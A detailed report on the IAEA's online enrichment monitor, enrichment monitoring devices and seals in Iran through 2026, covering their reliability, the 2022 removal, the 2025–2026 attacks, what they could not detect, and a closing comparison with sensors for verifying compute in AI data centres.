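
The OLEM may have continued on battery power, or it may have stopped when the batteries ran out. Even if it kept counting, its readings during the power failure would have been hard to interpret, because its correction for deposits assumes that the gas's enrichment stays constant while the pressure changes. Centrifuges that slow down no longer separate the isotopes properly, so the enrichment changes, while the pressure may change for unrelated reasons.

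After a restart, readings would again have been less certain for a time. When Smith and colleagues simulated the start-up of an OLEM, its readings were least certain during the first cylinder, before the software had collected ten hours of data. Readings would be similarly uncertain after a power cut if the monitor lost its stored background. If it kept the background, it could resume more accurately, provided that nothing near the pipe had changed.

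In its November 2023 report, the IAEA stated that it last verified the OLEM in June 2022, the month the monitor was removed. The entry gives only the date, so it does not show whether the monitor had worked without interruption after the power failure.

### Reliability of the IAEA's equipment worldwide

In 2016 the IAEA had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place around the world (IAEA). With so many devices, even a low failure rate regularly produces gaps to investigate.

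Engineers usually express reliability as availability, the share of time during which a device works. An availability of 99% allows almost 88 hours of failure a year. If each of the 400 sensors achieved it, about four would be out of action at any moment. The effect on inspectors depends on how long each failure lasts. Many one-minute gaps would give an operator little chance to change anything, whereas a single gap of three and a half days could cover several cylinders of enriched uranium.

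Duplicate parts can greatly reduce such gaps. If two detectors each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. The IAEA gave the OLEM duplicate parts and battery power for this reason. But the calculation does not apply when one event, such as a long power cut or a fire, affects both detectors. Duplication also does not protect against a growing deposit, which can distort both detectors' readings while they appear to be working normally.

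In 2019 IAEA staff spent 1,133 days in the field installing, maintaining and supporting equipment, 13% more than in 2018 (IAEA). The agency sent out about 7,000 pieces of equipment that year, and inspectors and technicians carried about 4,100 of them by hand. It also introduced software to track faults and record how staff had fixed them.

These numbers cannot give a failure rate because they combine repairs with new installations and routine support. They show that people still need to visit "unattended" equipment. Some visits to electronic seals are predictable, since the main batteries of the EOSS last two years. If the host country delays a visit, overdue maintenance can leave a gap in the record.

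The IAEA does not seem to have released the measured error of the online enrichment monitor at Natanz, its hours out of service, the number of false alarms or a list of repairs. There is no comparable public record for the electronic seals in Iran.

The IAEA probably has the data for a much better test than Oak Ridge or Smith's team could perform. From 2016 to early 2021, it had the OLEM's readings and laboratory results for samples from the same plant. Comparing the two for the same pipe and hours would show how large the monitor's errors were and whether they grew as deposits built up.

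## What happened to the equipment after Iran stopped applying the deal in 2021?

The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) ran for more than 15 months after Iran stopped applying the 2015 nuclear deal, but Iran did not let the IAEA see its readings. The IAEA removed the OLEM in June 2022 and installed new monitors at two other plants in 2023. Attacks in June 2025 damaged all three enrichment plants, and inspectors have not returned to check what is left of the equipment.

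### Fifteen months of recordings under seal

Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal on 23 February 2021. Two days earlier, it had agreed with the IAEA on a temporary arrangement for the equipment installed under the deal. The devices would stay in place and keep recording, the IAEA would service them, and the recordings would remain in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA would receive the recordings and use them to recover its continuity of knowledge.

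Iran let the IAEA service the equipment at the necessary three-month intervals, according to the agency's report to its board, *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022). The arrangement lasted 472 days for the OLEM, long enough for about five visits. Servicing a camera includes replacing its storage medium. The IAEA has not described the work on the OLEM, but technicians would at least have needed to make sure it had room for more data.

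If the OLEM produced a result every two hours, it added about 5,700 readings to the sealed store. Inspectors still visited the main Natanz plant regularly, though they could no longer get daily access on request. They could take samples and measure the uranium that Iran had already collected, but they could not use the OLEM, which was designed to give them quick results.

The electronic seals lost even more of their value, because under the new arrangement inspectors could find out when somebody had opened a seal only if Iran later released the data. The IAEA reported in May 2023 that it had no access to data from its enrichment monitors or electronic seals between 23 February 2021 and 10 June 2022. It also lost access to recordings from the equipment monitoring the surplus centrifuges, so it could not tell whether Iran had taken any out of storage.

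Seals on nuclear material remained in use because the IAEA applies them under the safeguards agreement. In May 2023, for example, inspectors verified that two fuel assemblies at a plant in Esfahan were still under IAEA seals.

If Iran had released the recordings, the IAEA would still have checked them. It planned to compare them with Iran's declarations to confirm their "integrity, comprehensiveness and accuracy". Digital signatures and serial numbers, where the equipment used them, could help confirm integrity and comprehensiveness. The accuracy of the OLEM's readings would have been harder to confirm, because uranium may have built up on the pipe wall during those 15 months, when analysts could not see the data. The analysts would probably have needed samples from the same period to correct for the buildup.

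Keeping the only copy of the recordings on site also meant that they could be destroyed, and encryption and signatures cannot recover lost data. In June 2021, an incident at the Karaj centrifuge workshop damaged some of the IAEA's equipment there and caused a loss of data. Iran did not let the agency install replacement cameras until December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in between.

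The IAEA also could not have used the OLEM to measure enrichment levels in Iran's most sensitive work, even with full access to its readings. The OLEM was at the main Natanz plant, where enrichment stayed at or below 5%, while Iran was enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow and to 60% at the pilot plant.

### The removal in June 2022

In a letter dated 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that the deal's cameras, the OLEM and a flow meter would be removed, and asked the agency to have inspectors present. Iran's stated reason was that its safeguards agreement did not require this equipment. The same day, the IAEA's board adopted a resolution criticising Iran for not explaining uranium traces at three undeclared locations.

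IAEA inspectors themselves removed 27 cameras, the OLEM and a flow monitor over three days. On 9 June they took down cameras at a research centre in Tehran and at two workshops in Esfahan. They removed the OLEM on 10 June and the flow monitor on 11 June. The flow monitor had measured production at a plant in Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors need and which is useful for making plutonium.

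That list does not include the electronic seals, but elsewhere in the same report the IAEA describes the removal on 10 June of "this monitoring equipment", which covers both the seals and the enrichment monitors. The IAEA does not say how many seals there were or where they had been.

The IAEA stored all the equipment at the sites where it had been in use and put its own seals on it, as agreed with Iran's atomic energy organisation. The recordings from the previous 15 months also stayed in Iran under IAEA seal.

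The IAEA warned that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings, but only if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. It did not explain how it chose that limit, but a longer gap leaves more production unverified. Suppose cameras had shown a workshop making 100 centrifuge rotor tubes a month. At that rate, a four-week gap would leave roughly 100 tubes in doubt, while an eleven-month gap would leave about 1,100 and also give the workshop time to expand.

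Iran did not allow the equipment back in time, and the IAEA's assessments became more pessimistic. In September 2022, more than 12 weeks after the removal, the IAEA still described steps that might repair some of the damage to its monitoring, including extra inspections and full access to Iran's records. By May 2023 it had concluded that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge and would need a new baseline. In May 2025 the IAEA wrote that it would "not be possible to restore" what it had lost.

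These assessments concern centrifuges and their parts, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate (the raw material for UF6). They do not list the enrichment level at the main Natanz plant among the losses, probably because inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium under the safeguards agreement. By May 2025, the inspectors had verified more than 19.5 tonnes of UF6 enriched to up to 5% that the plant had produced since February 2021.

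Losing the cameras did more lasting damage than losing the OLEM. Without the OLEM, inspectors had to wait until Iran removed uranium from the process before measuring it, and could only estimate the amount still inside. But they could still measure the uranium once it was in a cylinder. A workshop with no cameras could finish a centrifuge and move it somewhere unknown to inspectors.

The deal had allowed 30 cascades at the main Natanz plant, but 46 were enriching uranium at the end of August 2022 and 82 in May 2025. A single OLEM put back on the original pipes might have missed the product of the new cascades, depending on how Iran had connected them.

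### New monitors at Fordow and the pilot plant

In November 2022, Iran began producing uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow as well as at the pilot plant. Samples that the IAEA took at Fordow in January 2023 contained particles enriched to 83.7%. The IAEA then told Iran that it would inspect the plant more often and more intensively, and Iran agreed on 23 February.

On 4 March, the IAEA's Rafael Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed a joint statement on further monitoring. In late April and early May, the IAEA installed one enrichment monitoring device (EMD) at Fordow and another at the pilot plant. Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet based outside Iran, reported that the devices were on the only lines enriching uranium to 60%.

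The legal basis of the EMDs is slightly ambiguous. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, says in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) that the IAEA installed them under the safeguards agreement, not the 2015 deal. The IAEA recorded them in its safeguards reports, which supports this. But the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) also counts them as progress under the joint statement, in which Iran agreed to further monitoring "on a voluntary basis".

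These descriptions are compatible, because the safeguards agreement provides for instruments at strategic points and the joint statement helped the IAEA get these particular devices installed. The distinction would have mattered if Iran had wanted the devices removed. In 2022 Iran could argue that the OLEM went beyond its safeguards obligations, but that argument would have been weaker for devices that measured declared nuclear material under the safeguards agreement.

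| | OLEM | EMDs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Main Natanz plant | Fordow plant and pilot plant, one at each |
| Installed | January 2016 | Late April and early May 2023 |
| Enrichment level of the gas | Up to 3.67% until July 2019, then up to 5% | Up to 60% |
| Main purpose | To check the deal's cap | To detect changes in enrichment quickly |
| Legal basis | 2015 nuclear deal | Safeguards agreement |
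| IAEA access to readings | Until February 2021 | The IAEA evaluated data in 2023; later access is unclear |

The IAEA has not published the design of the EMDs, so it is unclear whether they use the same hardware as the OLEM. If they also count gamma rays from uranium-235, more highly enriched gas gives them a stronger signal. In the earlier example of a 10 cm pipe, gas enriched to 3% produces about 2.5 counts per second at the outlet of a single cascade, and gas enriched to 60% would produce about 50. At the higher rate, the detector would collect about 30,000 counts from the gas in ten minutes, with a random error of about 0.6%.

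That is precise enough to detect fairly small changes. In April 2021, for instance, Iran had declared uranium enriched to 60%, but samples showed up to 63%, a difference Iran attributed to fluctuations. A rise from 60% to 63% would increase the count from the gas by 5%, about eight times the random error in this example.

Wall deposits would remain a problem, because a deposit of 60% uranium also emits 20 times as many gamma rays as the same amount of 3% uranium. The OLEM's usual correction, which relies on pressure changes as cylinders fill, might work poorly on these lines. In the American simulation, a cylinder filled in ten hours. At Fordow, Iran was still using its first cylinder for 60% uranium in late February 2023, three months after production began, and its estimated output that spring was only about 11 grams of UF6 an hour. Unless the pressure varied for other reasons, the IAEA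 would have needed another way to estimate the deposit, such as samples taken by its inspectors.

### Commissioning and access to the readings

The IAEA told its board in June 2023 that the EMDs would help it detect variations in enrichment more quickly. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Grossi said at a press conference that the devices would alert the agency to another "oscillation" in real time.

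The IAEA's public reports on the EMDs do not appear to describe how the data travelled, so it is unclear whether "real time" meant that the readings went straight to Vienna. If they went only to a computer on site, the agency would not learn of a change until its next visit.

In September 2023 the IAEA reported that it had evaluated data from both devices and that they generally worked well. They were not yet ready for commissioning, or entry into regular service, which required technical adjustments and changes to operating procedures that the agency was still discussing with Iran. The agency did not specify these adjustments or changes. Calibration may have been one of the adjustments, but this is a guess.

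Later reports do not appear to settle whether the IAEA commissioned the EMDs. Its reports on the deal in May 2024 and May 2025 list only the OLEM under modern technologies, as expected, since the EMDs were not part of the deal. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) reports no progress on the joint statement over the previous year. A follow-up in August 2024 describes the statement as "effectively frozen since May 2023", the month the IAEA finished installing the devices.

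Iran told the IAEA in a mid-2025 note that its 60% enrichment and stockpile were "fully under the Agency's monitoring and verification". This is consistent with working EMDs, but inspectors were also measuring the product directly. By May 2025 the IAEA had verified all the 60% UF6 that Fordow had produced since November 2022.

In early May 2023 the IAEA also installed cameras at workshops in Esfahan that made centrifuge parts, but Iran refused access to their recordings. Iran said on 7 June that a law passed by its parliament had ended all transparency measures under the deal, and that the joint statement did not cover the camera data. Iran treated the cameras differently from the EMDs, probably because the safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, including the gas that the EMDs measured, whereas routine monitoring of centrifuge production had come from the deal.

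Servicing the cameras also became difficult. The IAEA's standard practice is to service them at least every three months, but Iran allowed the first service only after four months. The IAEA asked on 9 April 2024 to service them again, got no reply, and asked again on 3 May. Inspectors reached the cameras on 21 May and stored nearly five months of recordings under separate IAEA and Iranian seals, so that neither side could open the store without breaking the other's seals.

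Iran also withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors in September 2023. The safeguards agreement allowed this, but the IAEA complained that the withdrawal seriously affected its work, particularly at the enrichment plants. Losing inspectors able to service the EMDs and recognise misleading readings could have made the devices less useful.

The device at Fordow became more important in December 2024, when Iran began feeding uranium already enriched to 20% into the line that made 60% uranium. Murphy (2024) wrote in *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports* that monthly production there was set to rise from 5–7 kg to at least 35 kg. Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive safeguards at the plant. Between 8 February and 16 May 2025, Fordow produced almost nine-tenths of Iran's new 60% uranium, and the pilot plant produced the rest.

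### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped all field monitoring when the attacks began, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors (IAEA, 2025). The attacks damaged the main Natanz plant, the pilot plant and Fordow, including every site where the IAEA had installed an enrichment monitor.

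The EMD at the pilot plant was especially exposed because the 60% lines there were above ground. The EMD at Fordow was inside a mountain. Unless someone had moved it, the OLEM was still in storage at the main Natanz plant, where it had been since 2022. The IAEA has not reported whether any of the three devices survived.

The flow monitor may have been at even greater risk. The IAEA had stored it at the heavy water plant in Khondab, which was damaged in June 2025. In March 2026, satellite images showed severe damage there after another attack.

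Any readings stored only on the computers at the plants may have been destroyed too. These could include the OLEM's sealed recordings from 2021 and 2022. The IAEA still has the readings it collected before February 2021, and presumably any EMD data that inspectors had brought back or that the devices had sent to Vienna.

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections, but on 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The IAEA maintained that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

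The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA once more stopped its verification work there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant by 3 March. That could make it harder to reach anything still stored inside. The report, dated 4 June, does not mention the OLEM, the EMDs or the sealed recordings.

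Inspectors also cannot check any seals on Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had kept UF6 enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan). In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in satellite images and asked to inspect the material. The images cannot show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium. Any seals on the containers might show whether someone had opened them, but inspectors would have to enter the tunnels to check.

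Some electronic seals may also stop recording as their batteries run out. The main batteries of an EOSS seal last two years, so a seal whose batteries inspectors changed just before the attacks of June 2025 would need new ones by about June 2027.

### No return to the enrichment plants

By November 2026 inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed plants, despite a memorandum between the United States and Iran in June. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board, cites the agency's September report as showing that Iran allowed no access to any nuclear facility during the reporting period. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 12 to 15 September, but it does not enrich uranium.

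The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% as of 13 June 2025. The agency's guidelines call for monthly verification of such material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026, inspectors had therefore missed about 17 checks.

Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned their first visit for 13 June 2025 but had to cancel it when the attacks began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's November report as saying that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The IAEA has therefore been unable to install a monitor or seals there.

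Iran blames the attacks for the lack of access. In November, it told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued at a board meeting that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

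Iran also worries about how others might use inspection data. The Associated Press reported that, in a letter to the IAEA, Iran objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme and stressed the need for confidentiality. This concern could make Iran less willing to accept monitors that send readings abroad.

The IAEA has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Iran says it will fully resume its safeguards obligations once legal and practical conditions allow. Those obligations could provide a basis for new EMDs, but the OLEM's original task of checking that enrichment stayed within the deal's 3.67% limit no longer exists. The IAEA now also reports on Iran's compliance with Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment.

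## What could the monitors and seals not detect?

An enrichment monitor measures the gas in one pipe, and a seal covers one container, room or machine. Neither can detect uranium that goes elsewhere, and a monitor cannot measure how much uranium a plant has made. The IAEA filled these gaps with weighing, sampling and short-notice inspections. In January 2023, such inspections at Fordow revealed an undeclared change and traces of uranium enriched to 83.7%. Fordow had no enrichment monitor at the time.

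### Gas in other pipes

The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) at the main Natanz plant could measure gas only from the cascades connected to its pipe. Enrichment monitors can't simply be placed inside the cascades, because the gas pressure there is too low for them, according to *Proposal for Monitoring Within the Centrifuge Cascades of Uranium Enrichment Facilities* (Farrar, 2017). Farrar, who worked in radiation protection at Sandia, suggested using cheap dosimeters like those radiation workers wear, but nobody had yet designed or tested such a system.

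Inspectors therefore have to check the pipes by eye, comparing the cascade halls with photographs of the layout they verified earlier. Farrar doubts that they have time to do this thoroughly. If each of the 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed at Natanz had three pipes, an inspector who spent one second on each pipe would need more than four hours.

Swipe samples can reveal enrichment that a visual check misses, because tiny uranium particles escape when gas leaks or somebody opens a pipe. *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards*, a Los Alamos document, lists swipe sampling, random short-notice inspections and unannounced visits to cascade halls as ways to rule out undeclared enrichment. It lists seals for the narrower task of preserving continuity of knowledge between inspections.

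### The amount produced

If Natanz had produced twice as much uranium at 3.5%, the OLEM would still have shown 3.5%, because an enrichment level is a ratio. The IAEA therefore needed other measurements to check the deal's 300 kg limit on Iran's stock.

Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, name three things that inspectors at such plants worry about:

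- The operator enriches uranium above the declared level.
- The operator removes some of the declared uranium.
- The operator brings in undeclared uranium and makes extra low-enriched product from it.

An enrichment monitor helps mainly with the first. The standard inspection approach, which dates from 1983, did not explicitly address undeclared feed. The IAEA later added random inspections and a "mailbox", in which the operator files regular declarations that inspectors can check when they arrive. A trial at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, showed that this was practical.

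Weighing the uranium can detect much of what the enrichment monitors miss. Suppose a plant takes in 100 kg of natural uranium and makes 12.2 kg of product at 3.67% uranium-235 and 87.8 kg of tails at 0.30%. Together, the product and tails account for all the uranium and all the uranium-235. If the product cylinder holds only 10 kg, 2.2 kg is missing, even though every enrichment reading was correct.

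Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, studied how inspectors could check the material balance almost in real time. They considered a large commercial plant with eight units and 24 online enrichment monitors, one on each unit's feed, product and tails pipes. Scales under the cylinders would record how fast uranium entered and left each unit.

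This plan's weakness is that the IAEA would share the scales with the operator. Goldston and colleagues therefore recommended developing IAEA-sealed flow meters for the same pipes as the OLEMs. The simplest type measures the drop in pressure across a narrow section, but it must be installed inside the pipe. A more complicated type would send a pulse of neutrons into the gas and time the arrival of the resulting fission products downstream.

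Ordinary accountancy, which relies on weighing and sampling, also works much better at a plant as small as Natanz was under the deal than at a large commercial one. Boyer and colleagues assumed a measurement error of 0.2% and calculated that the yearly balance of a plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work a year would be uncertain by about 76 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the 75 kg that the IAEA treats as significant in low-enriched uranium. Scaled down to the roughly five tonnes a year that the deal allowed at Natanz, the uncertainty would have been about 0.13 kg.

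### Cascades shut for maintenance

When an operator shuts a unit for maintenance, the monitor on its pipe has no flow to measure, so its readings cannot show whether the staff are doing only the work they declared. Goldston and colleagues considered such a shutdown a way to evade all the instruments described above, including scales and flow meters.

An inspector can settle the question by visiting the cascade hall, which the IAEA's approach at many commercial plants allows at two hours' notice. But plants need regular maintenance, and a visit every time would burden both the inspectors and the operator.

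Goldston and colleagues therefore proposed instruments that would help the IAEA decide which shutdowns to inspect. Electronic seals could report when somebody used certain connections on the pipes. Lasers could detect hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when UF6 leaks into moist air. Cameras could report that the piping had changed without sending out pictures, which would protect the operator's secrets. Legitimate repairs can also cause these signals, so none of them would prove a violation, but an unusual number would justify an inspection.

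In Iran, the deal covered this gap by giving inspectors daily access on request. After they lost that right in February 2021, they could still make unannounced inspections under the safeguards agreement.

### Warning time and false alarms

How quickly inspectors need an alarm depends on the plant's size and how much enriched uranium it already has. Goldston and colleagues calculate, under idealized assumptions, that making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about five tonnes of separative work. The centrifuges that the deal allowed at Natanz would need roughly a year to do that much work, or less if they started with enriched uranium. The commercial plant in the study has 800 times the capacity of those centrifuges.

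Real production would be slower than in this calculation, because the operator would first have to prepare the plant. Goldston and colleagues still thought preparing the plant and producing the first bomb's worth might take only days. A laboratory result that arrives after three weeks would then be too late. They wanted unattended instruments to raise the alarm and inspectors to follow within hours. If the operator refused entry, the IAEA's director general could contact the country's foreign minister and, if necessary, call a meeting of the agency's board at a few hours' notice. They argued that the prospect of such a fast response would be a powerful deterrent.

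Goldston and colleagues suggested that each instrument might send a very short message every six hours, reporting whether it was working and whether a person needed to check the plant. This would only work if false alarms were extremely rare. The 24 OLEMs would send about 35,000 messages a year. If one in 1,000 were a false alarm, inspectors would rush to the plant unnecessarily about 35 times a year. To limit this to once in ten years, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 350,000.

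The IAEA could reduce false alarms by waiting for two independent signals. If two instruments each give a false alarm once in 1,000 messages, both will do so in the same six-hour period only about once in a million periods. False alarms will coincide more often if a single event, such as a legitimate repair, can trigger both instruments.

A later journal article, also titled *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated misuse over time and reached similar conclusions.

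### Undeclared sites

The OLEM was running at Natanz when inspectors found uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared. They took the samples at Turquzabad in February 2019 and at Varamin and "Marivan" in August 2020, according to the IAEA. They had access because Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that containers stored at Turquzabad had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both.

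The evidence from Varamin and "Marivan" concerned work in or before 2003, and the IAEA found no enrichment plant at any of the three places. But the case shows why a normal reading at a declared plant cannot rule out nuclear work elsewhere.

An intact seal on the centrifuge store in Hall B likewise could not show whether a workshop was making new centrifuges. To address this, the deal let inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge parts and uranium ore concentrate. A hidden plant would need both centrifuges and uranium, so inspectors had a chance of noticing if either went missing. Iran ended this monitoring in February 2021, when it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

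A hidden plant could be much smaller, and easier to conceal, if it started with enriched uranium from a declared plant. Boyer and colleagues calculated that enriching uranium from 5% to 90% takes about a quarter of the separative work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. Inspectors can guard against such diversion by weighing and sealing the declared stock and checking it often.

### The Fordow episode of January 2023

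At Fordow, Iran was using two connected cascades to enrich uranium to 60%. According to the IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023), inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January, and later that day Iran changed how the cascades were connected. Inspectors discovered the change at their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. The agency told Iran that it should have declared the change in advance under its safeguards agreement.

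On 22 January inspectors took swipe samples at the point where the plant draws off its product. Some of the particles contained uranium enriched to 83.7%. Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started production in November 2022 or while replacing a feed cylinder. Reuters' *Iran has uranium particles enriched to near bomb grade* (2023) noted that such spikes can happen by accident but this one was relatively large.

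The IAEA then sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November and found that its contents were still enriched to no more than 60%. After several meetings and a review of Iran's operating data, the agency wrote on 30 March that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It also found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60%.

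The IAEA's phrase "not inconsistent" is weaker than "consistent". The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the agency uses the double negative when it has too little evidence to confirm a country's account. The public record therefore supports an accident as a possible explanation but does not prove one.

### What a monitor at Fordow would have shown

A monitor would not have shown the new connections themselves. After the change, the 60% product came out of the other cascade, so a monitor on the original outlet would probably have recorded a difference, but one on a pipe shared by both cascades might not have.

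Whether a monitor would have revealed the 83.7% gas depends on how long that gas flowed, which nobody has established publicly. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the flow was steady and that the rest of the gas was enriched to exactly 60%. The cylinder contains 19.2 kg of UF6, the amount the IAEA had verified by 13 February. The ten-minute and two-hour intervals come from the American simulation of the OLEM, and the monitors the IAEA installed later may use different intervals.

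| Length of a spike to 83.7% | Highest ten-minute average | Highest two-hour average | Average in the cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 62.4% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 10 minutes | 83.7% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 hour | 83.7% | 71.9% | 60.0% |
| 1 day | 83.7% | 83.7% | 60.3% |

With two-hour averages, a ten-minute spike would have looked like a rise to 62%. Inspectors might have dismissed this as normal, since samples had shown up to 63% in 2021. An hour-long spike would have been obvious on the monitor but almost undetectable in the cylinder. The cylinder result therefore rules out a large amount of 83.7% uranium in that cylinder, but not a short burst.

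The real readings might have been less clear than the table suggests, because pressure can also vary during start-up or when operators change a feed cylinder, and this can distort the correction for wall deposits.

Swipe samples can preserve evidence of a spike that lasted only a minute and would be lost in an average, because a particle that forms from leaking gas keeps the enrichment level of that gas. But a swipe sample does not show how much gas reached that level or exactly when. It also takes time to analyse. Iran replied 29 days after the inspectors took the samples, so the results took at most that long.

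A monitor running since November 2022 would have been most useful for checking Iran's explanation, because inspectors could have looked for a spike at the times Iran suggested and seen how long it lasted. Instead, they had to compare Iran's operating data with their own findings, and the IAEA did not write its assessment until 67 days after the sampling.

### The case for and against continuous monitoring

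The IAEA cited the Fordow episode as proof that it could detect changes "in a timely manner". Finding the new connections took five days, which was quick for an inspection system but slow compared with how fast Iran could by then make weapons-grade uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated, in its analysis of the IAEA's May 2023 report, that Iran could make enough for one bomb in 12 days.

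The timing of the change is also a reason for continuous monitoring. Iran altered the cascades just after inspectors had left, when another visit was unlikely for a few days. Davenport (2023), in *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*, reports that Iran agreed to 50% more inspections at Fordow. If inspectors had usually visited every five days, the increase would have cut the interval to a little over three. A monitor keeps measuring between visits, but the IAEA can learn of a change before the next visit only if the readings are sent off-site.

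An enrichment monitor's value as a deterrent is harder to establish, because if it discourages an operator from enriching above the limit, there is no breach to observe. Iran's open breach of the 3.67% cap in 2019 shows only that a monitor does not deter a government willing to be caught.

Critics worry more about places without monitors. The Institute for Science and International Security warned in 2023 that Iran could take 60% enriched uranium from its declared stock and enrich it further at a secret site, using only three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges. Its *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) added that a deeply buried facility under construction near Natanz might include a new enrichment plant. An enrichment monitor at Fordow would not detect any of this. Inspectors could notice uranium missing from the stock, but only while they had access to it. By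 June 2026 the IAEA had no information about Iran's enriched uranium and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

Monitoring a declared plant can still make secret enrichment more difficult. An operator that cannot misuse the declared plant without risking detection must build another and supply it with centrifuges and uranium, which gives inspectors more opportunities to detect it. This depends on inspectors keeping track of both the centrifuges and the uranium. In 2023 they did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because Iran withheld the recordings from its workshops.

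In *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, Goldston (2025) considers it "very difficult" to verify that enrichment is only for peaceful purposes. He suggests that a modified version of the 2015 deal's restrictions and monitoring might make verification possible even at commercial plants. Restrictions on capacity and stocks lengthen the time an operator would need to make enough uranium for a bomb, which gives inspectors longer to respond to an alarm.

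## What could a sensor in an AI data centre measure in place of enrichment?

Nothing physical in an AI data centre is as informative as the enrichment level of uranium. The closest equivalent is the amount of computation used to train a model, which no sensor measures directly. Experiments from 2026 suggest that sensors can often detect training, and can sometimes detect when chips are doing undeclared work. Most of these experiments involved a single chip or a computer simulation.

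### Why enrichment suits a sensor

The enrichment level is a single number, physically linked to whether uranium can be used in a bomb. Bomb designs have improved since 1945, but none works with uranium enriched to only 3.67%. Uranium-235 also emits gamma rays that pass through a pipe wall, and no operator can switch them off. The 2015 nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, so inspectors knew which readings mattered.

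An AI data centre holds thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers use them for training, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and for inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Both consist largely of multiplications and additions, and the same chip can switch between training and inference in seconds.

The closest equivalent to an enrichment cap has been a threshold on the number of operations in a training run. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recount in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. That rule relied on self-reporting, but an agreement between rivals would need an outside verifier that could check such figures without trusting the host.

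Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how a verifier could do this, starting from a framework that the IAEA uses. They describe six layers of verification. Three rely on people, such as whistleblowers, and the other three on technology in or near the chips. The technical proposals use four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the verifier obtains | What it could help to check |
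|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | The current or power of a chip, a rack or a whole site | Whether chips are training, and roughly how much they compute |
| Network traffic | Data that pass between chips or leave the site | Whether many chips are working on one large job, and whether undeclared results leave |
| Counters on the chips | The chips' own readings of activity, memory use and temperature | Whether chips are training |
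| Logged work | Records of inputs and results, some of which the verifier recomputes | Whether the declared work happened as described |

### Why power is a poor count of operations

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter seems a natural way to count operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives a chip's power as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P₀ is everything else, such as idle power and cooling.

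The formula resembles that of the online enrichment monitor (OLEM), whose conversion factor stays the same as long as the pipe and detector don't change. But r depends on the software the host chooses to run. It changes with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it fetches them from and the voltage. For one older generation of chip technology, published estimates range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation.

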